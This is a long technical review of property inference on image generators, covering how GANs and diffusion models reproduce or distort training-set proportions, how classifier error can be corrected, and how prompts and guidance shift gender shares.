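Classifier error follows a simple formula. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of samples with the property that the classifier labels correctly, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of samples without it that the classifier labels positive by mistake. Then

$$c = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}.$$

The AFAD age classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. If 10% of the generated faces are young, it labels 17% as young (0.08 + 0.09). If 90% are young, it labels 73% as young (0.72 + 0.01). The estimate is correct only when a third of the faces are young, and otherwise falls between the true proportion and a third. This explains why Luo and colleagues' errors on AFAD grew as the proportion of young people rose. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their gender tests, where the estimates were worst for training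 sets with 70% men. They suggest that their classifier recognised women more reliably than men.

Anyone who knows the two rates can solve the formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{c - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

A reading of 17% becomes 0.07/0.7, or 10%, and a reading of 73% becomes 0.63/0.7, or 90%. The same idea applies to properties with several values, using a table of error rates for every pair of values and a set of linear equations.

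Statisticians have long studied this problem under the name quantification, which means estimating how common each class is in a set of unlabelled examples. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) describes plain counting of predicted labels as the field's "strawman baseline", which any proper method should beat. It traces the correction above, known as adjusted classify and count, to a 2005 paper by Forman. The attacks on GANs and diffusion models described so far all use plain counting.

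Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung tested the correction on generated images in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023). They wanted to know whether generators produce men and women equally often, which requires the same count. They paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. They then compared the counts from these labels with the raw and corrected counts from several classifiers.

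| Generator | Classifier (average accuracy) | Women, by hand | Raw count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 (97%) | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 (86%) | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, prompt ending "an individual" | CLIP (99%) | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |

The correction removes most of the error in all three cases. For VGG-16, putting the published error rates into the formula gives 62.6%, not 63.6%, which is still far better than the raw count. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the error. Two classifiers with 88% accuracy at recognising black hair gave 59.9% and 56.6% for the same generator, when the true figure was 64.3%.

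Teo and colleagues also ran the test on batches of real photographs with known proportions. When 90% of the people were young, the uncorrected estimate was 69.0% and the corrected one was 90.5%. When half were men, a classifier that mislabeled men and women equally often was right without correction because its mistakes cancelled out. Several of Luo and colleagues' comparisons fix the training proportion at 50%, so they can make a classifier look more accurate than it would at 10% or 90%.

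### When the correction fails

The correction divides by TPR - FPR, so it magnifies any noise in the count. With the AFAD classifier, a standard error of 2 points becomes 2.9, and with a classifier that barely separates the two groups, the estimate is too noisy to use. Low proportions are especially sensitive to errors in the FPR. If the AFAD classifier's FPR were really 0.15 instead of 0.10, a reading of 17% would mean that 3% of the faces were young, not 10%. A reading of 73% would mean about 89% instead of 90%. The formula returns a negative proportion if the reading is below the assumed FPR.

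The correction also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on the generated samples as on the labelled examples used to measure those rates. The quantification literature calls the required condition prior probability shift, or label shift, meaning that the class proportions may change but the examples within each class must look the same. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the correction is unbiased under this condition, and contrasts it with covariate shift, where the mix of examples changes but the probability that an example of a given appearance has the property stays the same. Under covariate shift the error rates can change, so the correction can make an estimate worse. Averaging the classifier's probabilities is better in that case, provided they are accurate.

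Generated images can violate the condition. A blurry face may be harder to classify than a sharp one, and a generator may produce mostly young men when the men in the real images were of all ages. Teo and colleagues measured their rates on real images and found that they were close to the rates on generated images. However, they worked with well-known face generators and had similar real faces to measure on.

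Other methods of estimating label shift can improve the estimate, but they also assume that the classifier behaves the same way on generated images as on real ones. Expectation-maximisation, for example, uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. It starts with a guess at the proportion, adjusts each sample's probability to fit the guess, averages the results to get a new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), this approach with well-calibrated probabilities has significantly outperformed corrections based on error rates. The paper's own method did better still on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

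Zhou and colleagues used a downloaded gender classifier on samples from GANs trained on the Asian faces of AFAD. The classifier was poorly matched to these faces, having been trained on IMDB-WIKI, a collection of photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia. For training sets with 30% men, the average estimate was 59%. The classifier also labelled 56% of the real training images as men, so it caused nearly all of the 29-point error. It must have labelled at least 37% of the women as men. An observer who had measured its error rates on IMDB-WIKI photographs would probably have applied the wrong correction, and could not have discovered the mistake from the samples.

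A second downloaded gender classifier, trained on another set of faces, did well on the same task, and a digit classifier trained on the separate EMNIST dataset worked on MNIST. Changing the classifier's architecture made little difference. For CelebA training sets with 30% men, the average estimates were between 26% and 31%. The classifier's accuracy on the kind of image being classified matters more than its architecture.

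The IMDB-WIKI case also affects how to interpret a test by Hu and Pang on publicly available diffusion models. The models' training set, FFHQ, contains 70,000 faces with no gender or age labels, so Hu and Pang treated their classifier's estimates for the training images as the truth. The estimates from generated images were within 4 points of those. This comparison cancels out most of the classifier error, so it is a reasonable way to study generator error. It doesn't show how far off an outsider's estimate would be, because an outsider has no training images to compare with. Measured this way, the IMDB-WIKI classifier's error would have been 3 points instead of 29.

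The simplest remedy may be to label some samples by hand. Labeling 500 samples brings the sampling error down to about 2 points and takes less than an hour and a half at ten seconds each, though Luo and colleagues dismiss hand labeling as costly and time-consuming. Comparing these labels with a classifier's would also show how often the classifier errs on generated images, so the observer could correct its count over a much larger sample. People make mistakes too, particularly when judging whether a face is 20 or 30 years old.

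Even perfect labels measure only the proportion among generated samples. For text-to-image models, that proportion depends on the prompt. In Teo and colleagues' hand-labeled samples from Stable Diffusion, 22.6% were women when the prompt ended in "one person" and 54.8% when it ended in "a person". Their two GANs take no prompt, but the faces they generated were more evenly balanced across a range of attributes than the CelebA-HQ images they were trained on.

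## GANs: what their samples show and where they mislead

Zhou and colleagues ran the first property inference attacks on generative models, using four types of GAN and five tasks. For each task they trained 40 GANs, eight at each of five proportions of the property in the training data, from 30% to 70%. They then drew 20,000 random samples from each GAN and used a property classifier to count how many had the property. The table gives the average absolute errors in percentage points, with the last column for a second method in which the observer chooses the latent codes.

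| Property and dataset | GAN | Training examples | Error, 20,000 random samples | Error, 100 chosen codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, CelebA | WGAN-GP | 40,000 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Male, AFAD | PGGAN | 10,800 | not stated | 7.2 |
| Aged 18 to 20, AFAD | PGGAN | 10,800 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Digit 0, MNIST | DCGAN | 3,000 | not stated | 4.9 |
| Income above $50,000, US Census Income | TGAN | 4,200 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

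Counting random samples worked well for gender on CelebA and for income, with errors of 2 or 3 points, compared with 12 points from always answering 50%. A GAN can evidently reveal a training proportion without producing convincing images, since the image GANs had average FIDs between 29 and 49 and their pictures were at most 64 pixels wide.

The age result, at 9.7 points, is barely better than always answering 50%. Zhou and colleagues blame their age classifier, which was only about 80% accurate. That is plausible, but it depends on how the mistakes were split between the age groups. A classifier that mislabelled 20% of both groups would be off by only 4.8 points on average over the five proportions, because many of its mistakes would cancel out. One that missed 30% of the young faces and mislabelled 10% of the older ones would also be 80% accurate on a balanced set, but it would be off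 by 10 points. The classifier could explain the whole error, or the GANs could be responsible for part of it. Zhou and colleagues could have separated the two causes by running the age classifier on the training images, as they did with their mismatched gender classifier.

### Choosing the latent codes

An observer who can choose the latent codes might get by with fewer samples. In Zhou and colleagues' second method, the observer first trains 100 shadow GANs, 20 at each of the five proportions, on data similar to the target's. The observer then searches for one set of codes $z_1, \dots, z_m$ that gives the right count on all the shadow GANs at once, by minimising

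$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} \mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(G_k(z_i)),\; r_k\Big).$$

Here $G_k$ is a shadow GAN, $r_k$ is its known training proportion, $f$ is the property classifier, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows with the gap between the counted and true proportions. With an ideal set of 100 codes, a shadow GAN trained on 30% men would generate 30 men, and one trained on 70% men would generate 70. The observer sends the same codes to the target GAN and counts the men it generates.

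Below about 150 samples, the optimised codes usually gave better estimates than the same number of random codes, though not on CelebA. With more samples, random codes tended to do better, and they don't require shadow GANs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the optimised codes suit an observer who pays for each sample or wants to avoid attention, but that observer still has to train 100 GANs to save a few hundred queries. On CelebA, the average error was 9.8 points with 100 codes and 12.6 with 200, which is worse than always answering 50%.

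The optimised codes were also no more accurate than ideal random sampling. With a perfect generator and a perfect classifier, 25 random samples would be off by about 7.7 points on average and 100 samples by about 3.8. Across the five tasks, the optimised codes were off by 7.7 to 14.9 points with 25 samples and by 4.5 to 10.1 with 100.

One possible reason is that the codes don't transfer well. Two GANs that start training from different random weights are unlikely to turn the same code into the same kind of face, so codes tuned on shadow GANs may act much like random codes on the target. This would also explain why the method still worked on CelebA when the shadow GANs had a different architecture and different training photographs.

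Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on 21 target GANs trained on data with 20% men, which is outside the 30% to 70% range that the shadow GANs covered. The estimate was within 2 points of the truth for 8 of the 21 targets (38%). This shows that the method can give answers below 30%, but it is weak evidence that the optimisation helped. With 100 random samples from a generator that produced exactly 20% men, the estimate would be less than 2 points off 29% of the time and at most 2 points off 47% of the time.

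### Does the proportion help to identify members?

Zhou and colleagues raised the AUC of a membership inference attack from 0.52 to 0.61 by adjusting its threshold for the candidate's gender. The original attack measures the distance from a candidate record to the most similar generated sample, subtracts the same distance for a reference GAN, and labels the candidate a member if the result is below a threshold. The improved attack adds $2(2P-1)$ to the threshold, where $P$ is the inferred share of the training set that has the candidate's gender. If 30% of the training faces are men, the threshold rises by 0.8 for a woman and falls by 0.8 for a man, so the attack is more likely to label women as members.

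The target GANs had trained on 2,048 faces, and the test added 6,144 faces that were not in the training set. Zhou and colleagues don't give the gender mix of these non-members, but the result depends heavily on it. Suppose an observer ignores the distances altogether and simply ranks every woman above every man. If $w_1$ is the share of women among members and $w_0$ the share among non-members, and ties count as half, this ranking has an AUC of

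$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{w_1 - w_0}{2}.$$

With 70% women among the members and 50% among the non-members, gender alone would give an AUC of 0.60, which would account for nearly the whole improvement. If 60% of the non-members were women, as in CelebA overall, the AUC would be 0.55. If both groups had the same share of women, it would be 0.50, and the adjustment should not help.

Two other findings suggest that the improvement comes mostly from gender. The improvement was larger when the training set was more unbalanced. With 30% men in the training set, the AUC hardly changed when the inferred proportion of men was too low, but it fell back to the original level as the inferred proportion approached 50%. An observer therefore needs to know which gender is in the majority, but not the exact proportion. Knowing that a dataset is mostly female makes any woman a more likely member, but it doesn't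 help distinguish a woman who was in the data from one who wasn't.

### Why the adversarial objective tolerates missing modes

The CelebA result supports the premise that a GAN reproduces the training proportion, but GAN training does not guarantee it. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that an ideal GAN matches the data relies on a discriminator of unlimited capacity. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied discriminators with a limited number of parameters, $p$. In its simplest form, their measure of the difference between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

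$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \Big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\Big|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of discriminators of that size. This is the largest gap that any of them can produce between its average output on one distribution and its average output on the other.

They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a random sample of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ or more real images is almost certainly within $\varepsilon$ of the full distribution by this measure. A generator that produced only those images would therefore pass every discriminator in the set, however many other real images it left out. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

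This is less damaging for property inference than it sounds, because a large random collection of faces would still contain about the right share of men. If a discriminator in $\mathcal{F}$ could also classify gender perfectly, a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ would mean that the share of men was wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a training proportion of 30% could become anywhere from 28% to 32%. But a group that made up 1% of the training set could disappear within the same limit, so small groups are much less well protected than large ones.

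The protection also holds only if training brings the distance close to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, restates a related theorem about this kind of limited discriminator and notes that the theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training finds the equilibrium or whether the generator covers every mode.

### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether real GANs lack variety to this extent. Their test uses the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of only 23 people there is a slightly better than even chance that two share a birthday. If all $N$ outcomes are equally likely, the probability that $s$ random draws contain a repeat is roughly

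$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right).$$

Suppose a generator can produce only 365 different faces, all equally often. With $s = 23$ and $N = 365$, the formula gives a 52% chance that a batch contains a repeat. Someone who didn't know the number of faces, but found repeats in about half of all batches of 23, could estimate it from the batch size. Arora and Zhang's rule of thumb, squaring the batch size, gives 529. Solving the formula for a probability of one half gives 382, which is closer to 365.

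Generated faces are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang used software to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs for near-duplicates by eye. For a DCGAN trained on CelebA, a batch of about 400 had at least an even chance of containing a near-duplicate pair. By their rule, the GAN could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in the dataset. ALI, a GAN variant that also learns to map images back to latent codes, needed a batch of 1,000, which suggests about a million faces. The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the cause was a lack of variety, not memorisation. Variety grew with the size of the discriminator before levelling off, broadly as the theory predicts.

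A GAN can produce much more variety for some kinds of image than for others. CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 pictures each of aeroplanes and cars. Arora and Zhang sampled images from a Stacked GAN trained on it and needed about 500 aeroplanes to find a duplicate, but only about 50 cars. This suggests that the GAN can generate about 250,000 distinct aeroplanes and 2,500 distinct cars.

A generator with low variety can still get proportions right. If 30% of the training faces are men, a generator limited to 160,000 faces could still produce men 30% of the time, and counting its samples would then give the correct share. Conversely, a GAN that produced millions of different women but no men would pass the test. A single overused picture can also make a varied generator fail. If 10% of the samples are the same picture, a batch of 20 will contain it at least twice about 61% of the time, even if all the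 other samples are different.

### When GANs exaggerate a majority

Two studies measured the proportions themselves and found large errors. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at US universities, most of them white men. They trained a DCGAN and a ProGAN (also called PGGAN) on the headshots and paid people to label 50 real faces and 150 from each GAN.

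The labellers judged 20% of the real faces to be mostly feminine, but only 6.67% of the DCGAN's. The ProGAN's share of feminine faces did not collapse in the same way. The share of non-white faces was 24% in the real images, 1.33% in the DCGAN's and 11.33% in the ProGAN's. Jain and colleagues argue that these shares fell because the generator learns only from the discriminator's feedback, and the discriminator rarely sees minority faces during training, so it gives little help in producing them.

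Only 50 real faces were labelled, so the share of women in the dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. The DCGAN results are still unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.0032 for gender and far lower for race. The ProGAN result is weaker. Jain and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.001, but the test that reproduces their DCGAN figures gives 0.014.

A GAN can also favour one group when the training set is balanced. *RepFair-GAN* (Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues, 2022) trained a basic GAN on photographs of house numbers, half of which had been darkened. Averaged over several training runs, the GAN produced about 60% dark images and 40% normal ones. The classifier used to count them was 98% accurate, so most of the 10-point excess of dark images must have come from the generator. A GAN trained on handwritten digits, half with black backgrounds and half with white, also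 overproduced one group, with a gap of about 18 points between the two.

Kenfack and colleagues trace the imbalance to gradients, the values used to adjust a network's weights. During training, the discriminator's gradients grew larger for one group than for the other, and the generator came to favour the group with the larger gradients. When they capped the size of the gradients for each group, the gap on the digits shrank from 18 points to 3. Their method also gives the discriminator equal numbers of real batches from the two groups, which could itself restore some balance. However, the imbalance returned when they set the cap too high, so the cap seems to matter.

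These errors would seriously mislead an outsider. Someone counting the DCGAN's professors would conclude that about 7% of those in the training data were women, and someone counting the house numbers would wrongly conclude that most of the training images were dark. Zhou and colleagues' results don't rule out such errors, because the GANs in their five main tasks all had training proportions between 30% and 70%, whereas the groups that shrank in Jain and colleagues' experiment made up less than a quarter of the data. Zhou and colleagues also counted random samples from a GAN trained on all ten digits, where each group was smaller, but they summarise the result with a cosine similarity, which can hide sizable errors.

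### What newer GANs have changed

Zhou and colleagues used architectures published between 2015 and 2018. Later research on property inference has mostly turned to other generators, and Wang and colleagues cited only one study for GANs when they reviewed earlier attacks in September 2026. Research on bias is a better guide to how newer GANs behave, because it also compares generated proportions with real ones.

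Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues report the most encouraging result in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022). They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a later and much better face generator, on three sets of 12,000 faces in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest white. People labelled 1,000 images from each model. In all three cases, the training proportion fell within the 95% confidence interval around the proportion in the generated images. The same was true for a model trained on FFHQ, where the labellers judged only 4% of a sample of the training faces to be Black. A test of this size can't reliably detect errors smaller than about 3 percentage points on a balanced set, but it would have detected a collapse like the DCGAN's.

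The three models had FIDs between 5.6 and 5.7, compared with 29 to 49 for Zhou and colleagues' image GANs. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that GANs with lower FIDs can preserve proportions better.

A GAN can score well on image quality and still misrepresent how common attributes are in its training data. For *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained BigGAN, a large GAN from 2018, and several diffusion models on CelebA. They compared how often a classifier found each of 40 attributes in the generated faces and in real ones. BigGAN's proportions were further off than those of the largest diffusion model, although the two had similar scores for image quality and diversity. The researchers suggest mode collapse as a possible cause.

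*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, gave systematically lower realism scores to faces from some groups, especially Black men. Such a bias could lead a generator to produce fewer of those faces, but the study measured only the scores, not how often each group appeared in the output.

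Truncation, a common way to improve image quality, can make a GAN produce the wrong proportions even if it has learned the right ones. It moves the latent codes towards their average, so the model produces fewer unusual faces. When Maluleke and colleagues applied it to StyleGAN2-ADA trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at a setting of 0.5. For a model trained mostly on Black faces, truncation increased their share. The labellers also rated the more heavily truncated FFHQ images as better. An owner who wants attractive samples therefore has a reason to use truncation, and an outsider with only the published file may not know it was used.

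## Diffusion models: how closely samples follow the training proportions

Diffusion models learn without a discriminator, by removing noise added to the training images. This training favors keeping each kind of image at about its true share more directly than GAN training does. In tests on faces, the inferred share of men has mostly been within 5 percentage points of the true share when nothing steers the output. Text-to-image services steer the output through prompts and a setting called guidance, which can move the shares much further from the training proportions.

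### Why the denoising loss preserves proportions

Predicting the noise in an image is equivalent to predicting the clean image behind it. For a noisy input $x_t$, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of all $n$ training images:

$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

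Each training image contributes one term to the average, and images more likely to have produced the noisy input get more weight. When noise hides the input image completely, all the weights are equal, so if 300 of 1,000 training faces are men's, men's faces make up 30% of the average. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive a matching result for grouped data, where each group's share of the data multiplies its weight at every noise level.

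Suppose each face were a single number, +1 for a man and -1 for a woman, and 30% were men. At the start of generation, the best guess is the average, 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4. As the noise falls, the guess moves towards +1 or -1, depending on the input. A deterministic sampler, which follows a fixed path from each starting value, sends the highest 30% of starting values to +1 and the rest to -1. If the starting values follow a standard bell curve, the boundary is at 0.52.

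A network that left out men would make a large error every time a male face came up in training. Small errors in the proportion add much less to the loss, especially at heavy noise, where the model already determines some broad features. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) reports that even the first prediction captures an image's layout and main colours. The standard loss measures error in the predicted noise, so it multiplies a squared error in the predicted image by $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, which is only about 0.01 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01. In the one-number example, moving the boundary from 0.52 to 0.67 would cut the share of men from 30% to 25%.

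A network that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce each of its $n$ training images with probability $1/n$, so its samples would match the training proportions but include no new images. Real models generate new faces because their capacity is limited and training stops before it reaches that minimum. These same imperfections can make the proportions in their samples differ from those in the training data. The sampler adds further errors because it takes a limited number of steps and starts from pure noise, whereas even the noisiest training inputs contain a faint trace of the original images.

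### Twenty models of celebrity faces

Hu and Pang measured this drift in experiments first published in 2023. They trained 20 diffusion models on CelebA faces 64 pixels wide, one for each combination of four model types and five proportions of men, from 10% to 50%. They used three samplers. The predictor-corrector (PC) sampler adds fresh noise at each of 1,000 steps. The other two are deterministic. ODE is a general-purpose solver for differential equations, and DPM is a faster solver that takes 40 steps. The table gives the average error in the inferred share of men, in percentage points.

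| Model | Training images | PC | ODE | DPM | All samplers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPSDE | 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| DDPM | 1,000 | 1.16 | 4.52 | 4.04 | 3.24 |
| SMLD | 50,000 | 2.84 | – | – | 2.84 |
| VESDE | 50,000 | 3.88 | – | – | 3.88 |
| All models | | 2.24 | 2.78 | 2.52 | |

Always answering 30% would be off by 12 points on average, so the samples clearly reveal something about the training set in every case. Comparisons between samplers are harder to justify because the averages in the bottom row cover different models, as SMLD and VESDE support only PC. Hu and Pang rank PC slightly ahead of the other samplers, but on the two models that work with all three, its average error is 1.12 points, less than half that of either alternative.

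The PC results are also the noisiest, because PC is slow and Hu and Pang drew only 500 images per model with it, compared with 50,000 for the others. With so few images, even a perfect generator and classifier would be off by about 1.5 points on average. The PC errors for DDPM and VPSDE are smaller than that, so they show no sign of drift, but they are also too noisy to detect a drift of one point. VESDE's errors are too large to be due to chance. It produced 14.0% men when the training data had 20%, and 23.2% when the training data had 30%.

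The ranking of the models doesn't separate the effect of model type from that of dataset size, because VPSDE and DDPM were trained on 1,000 images and the other two on 50,000. Models are also more likely to memorise small training sets, and a model that copies its training images will get their proportions right. VPSDE's FID of about 6 with the ODE sampler may be a sign of copying, since even new photographs of celebrities would probably have a higher FID against a reference set of only 1,000 images. If VPSDE is copying, its result is weak evidence about models that generate new faces, and its samples would leak training images, which is more serious than leaking a proportion.

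Hu and Pang varied the size of the training set for DDPM while keeping the share of men at 30%. Their estimates of that share stayed between 25% and 30%. With the DPM sampler, the estimate was 25% for the model trained on 1,000 images, about 29% for 10,000 and about 26% for 50,000, so there is no steady trend. They trained only one model per size, so differences of a few points may just be variation between training runs.

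### Does the error come from the classifier or the generator?

With the DPM sampler, DDPM appeared to produce too few men in all five settings:

| Men in the training set | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men among DDPM samples | 7.05% | 14.85% | 24.99% | 36.56% | 46.37% |
| Men among VPSDE samples | 10.29% | 19.18% | 28.16% | 38.57% | 49.37% |

The DDPM figures could be low because the generator made too few men or because the classifier mistook men for women. But a classifier with fixed error rates can't explain the figures alone. It would have to label at least 29.5% of the men as women to report 7.05% when 10% of the faces are men. It would then also have to label at least 22% of the women as men to report 46.37% when half the faces are men, and that many false positives would have raised the 7.05% figure to at least 27%. The classifier was also nearly exact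 on VPSDE, which trained on the same photographs. It may still have done worse on DDPM's less realistic images, but most of the gap probably comes from generation.

The sampler seems largely responsible, because the same DDPM networks came much closer to the true proportions with PC, at 19.2% for a true 20% and 28.0% for a true 30%. This is possibly because DDPM learns to denoise at 1,000 fixed noise levels, while a deterministic solver may need predictions at levels in between. VPSDE trains on a continuous range of levels, so it wouldn't have this problem.

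Randomness in the sampler doesn't always help, though. On the public models trained on FFHQ, where the earlier comparison between generated and training images found gaps of up to 4 points, the deterministic sampler had an average error of 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the random one, using 50,000 images per count. On both models, the random sampler generated too many smiling faces and too few with glasses.

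Hu and Pang also took ten snapshots of one VPSDE model during training and found that inference became more accurate as FID improved. That is plausible early in training, when the images are still poor, but their other results show that it isn't a general rule. The ODE sampler gave DDPM better FIDs than the DPM sampler did, about 17 to 18 compared with 23 to 24, but slightly larger errors in the share of men.

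### Clear-cut and graded properties

Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison with BigGAN came up earlier, made the most thorough later measurement. Besides the CelebA models, they trained models on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, and used no prompts or guidance for either dataset. They generated 10,000 images from each saved version of a model and ran the same classifier on the generated and real images.

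For clear-cut properties, such as being male, bald or wearing glasses, the average gap on CelebA fell to 0.71 points. For graded ones, such as being young, smiling or having a big nose, the gap never fell below 3.25 points. The equivalent figures for clothing were 0.98 and 4.73 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the classifier's thresholds fall. Few faces score near the threshold between male and female, so a slight change in the generated faces hardly affects that count, but many score near the threshold between young and not young. If 4% of all faces scored just below the threshold for "young" and their generated versions scored just above it, the share of young people would rise by 4 points even though the faces had barely changed. An outsider should therefore trust a count of men more than a count of young people, even when the classifier is equally accurate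 on both.

Their results also suggest that image quality is not a reliable guide to accurate proportions. On CelebA, the proportions kept fluctuating after 300,000 training steps, when the quality scores had levelled off. In a smaller model, the average gap between generated and training proportions even grew after that point, with little change in quality. The version of a model with the best images did not always have the smallest gap.

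Zhang and colleagues compared generated images with a separate validation set because the classifier might have overfitted to the training images. The training and validation sets come from the same collection, so this comparison can't show whether a model follows its own training set or the wider population. That distinction matters for property inference, and Hu and Pang's design can test it because they set the proportions by hand.

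Few researchers have repeated that design. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues cited only one study that estimates proportions from diffusion samples, although Luo and colleagues had also made such estimates.

### What a prompt leaves to infer

The models so far generate random samples from everything they have learned. A text-to-image model, or a class-conditional model that takes a label such as "smiling", generates only what the user requests. If $P(c)$ is the share of training images with caption $c$, the overall share of men is

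$$P(\text{man}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{man} \mid c).$$

The user chooses how often each prompt $c$ appears, which replaces the training distribution $P(c)$, so the samples can reveal only $P(\text{man} \mid c)$, the share of men within each prompt. Suppose a training set contains only nurses, 10% of them men, and engineers, 80% of them men. Someone who requests equal numbers of each will get 45% men. If nine tenths of the training images show nurses, only 17% of the training images show men. The observer can correct the estimate only by weighting the two groups by their size in the training data, not by drawing more samples.

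Even the share within one prompt is hard to compare with the training data, because users and caption writers describe images differently. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this in Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images and captions from LAION, a public web dataset. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation.

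They measured amplification as how much further the share of women was from 50% in the generated images than in the training images. It averaged 12.57 points, but shrank as they made the captions and prompts more alike:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
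| Captions most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

About 60% of the captions stated a person's gender, and this was more common when that gender was unusual for the job. For mechanics, captions stated gender in 68% of the images of women and 30% of the images of men. Women appeared in 25% of all training images of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions had no gender words. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated. The model therefore reproduced the proportions in images with captions like the prompt fairly accurately, although it appeared to exaggerate the imbalance in the full training set.

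The figure of 0.68 makes the model look more faithful than it is, because many of those prompts stated the person's gender and the images matched it 98% of the time. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words are a fairer measure. But this is also an average, and the model exaggerates the gender imbalance for some occupations and reduces it for others. These errors offset each other, so the errors for individual occupations can be larger.

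An outsider who finds 10% women among generated engineers cannot tell that the figure describes only certain captions. Changing the prompt's wording can also reverse which gender is in the majority. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Any estimate from a text-to-image model should therefore use several wordings, and a wide spread between their results is a reason not to trust the average.

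### Comparing Stable Diffusion with a fully labelled dataset

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people or groups across LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They then generated 742,000 images with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts for 3,710 social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each category with enough data, they compared the share of women in the generated images with the share in training images whose captions contained the category's name.

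A straight line through the results explained 64% of the variation between categories for one version and 63% for the other, so the training data strongly influence the output even across thousands of categories. The fit is less useful to an observer trying to recover a particular share, because it leaves typical errors about 60% as large as the original spread. The output shares also need not equal the training shares. A category with 30% women in the data could consistently come out at 15% without weakening the fit. An outsider wouldn't know the line, because finding it requires the training data.

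The models were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B dataset, so some of the scatter may come from differences between the datasets, although Girrbach and colleagues expected the mix to be similar. Errors in the software's gender labels could add more scatter, although human checkers found no men labeled as women or women labeled as men.

### How guidance changes the mix

Most text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance to make images match the prompt more closely. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, then exaggerates the difference:

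$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

At $w = 1$, guidance is off and the model uses the prompted prediction alone. Higher values approximately sample from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, which favours images that fit the prompt especially well. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* notes that this systematically suppresses rarer kinds of image. If the prompt fits all men equally well and all women equally well, the odds of a man become

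$$\frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})} \times \left(\frac{P(c \mid \text{man})}{P(c \mid \text{woman})}\right)^{w}.$$

Suppose half of the people in the training images are men, but 75% of the engineers are. Without guidance, the model produces 75% men for "engineer". At $w = 2$ it produces 90%, and at $w = 3$ it produces 96%. If 80% of the people were men instead, women would be slightly more common among engineers than in the training images overall, and $w = 3$ would reduce the share of men to 63%. Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from the average image, which can shrink the majority group's share as well as increase it.

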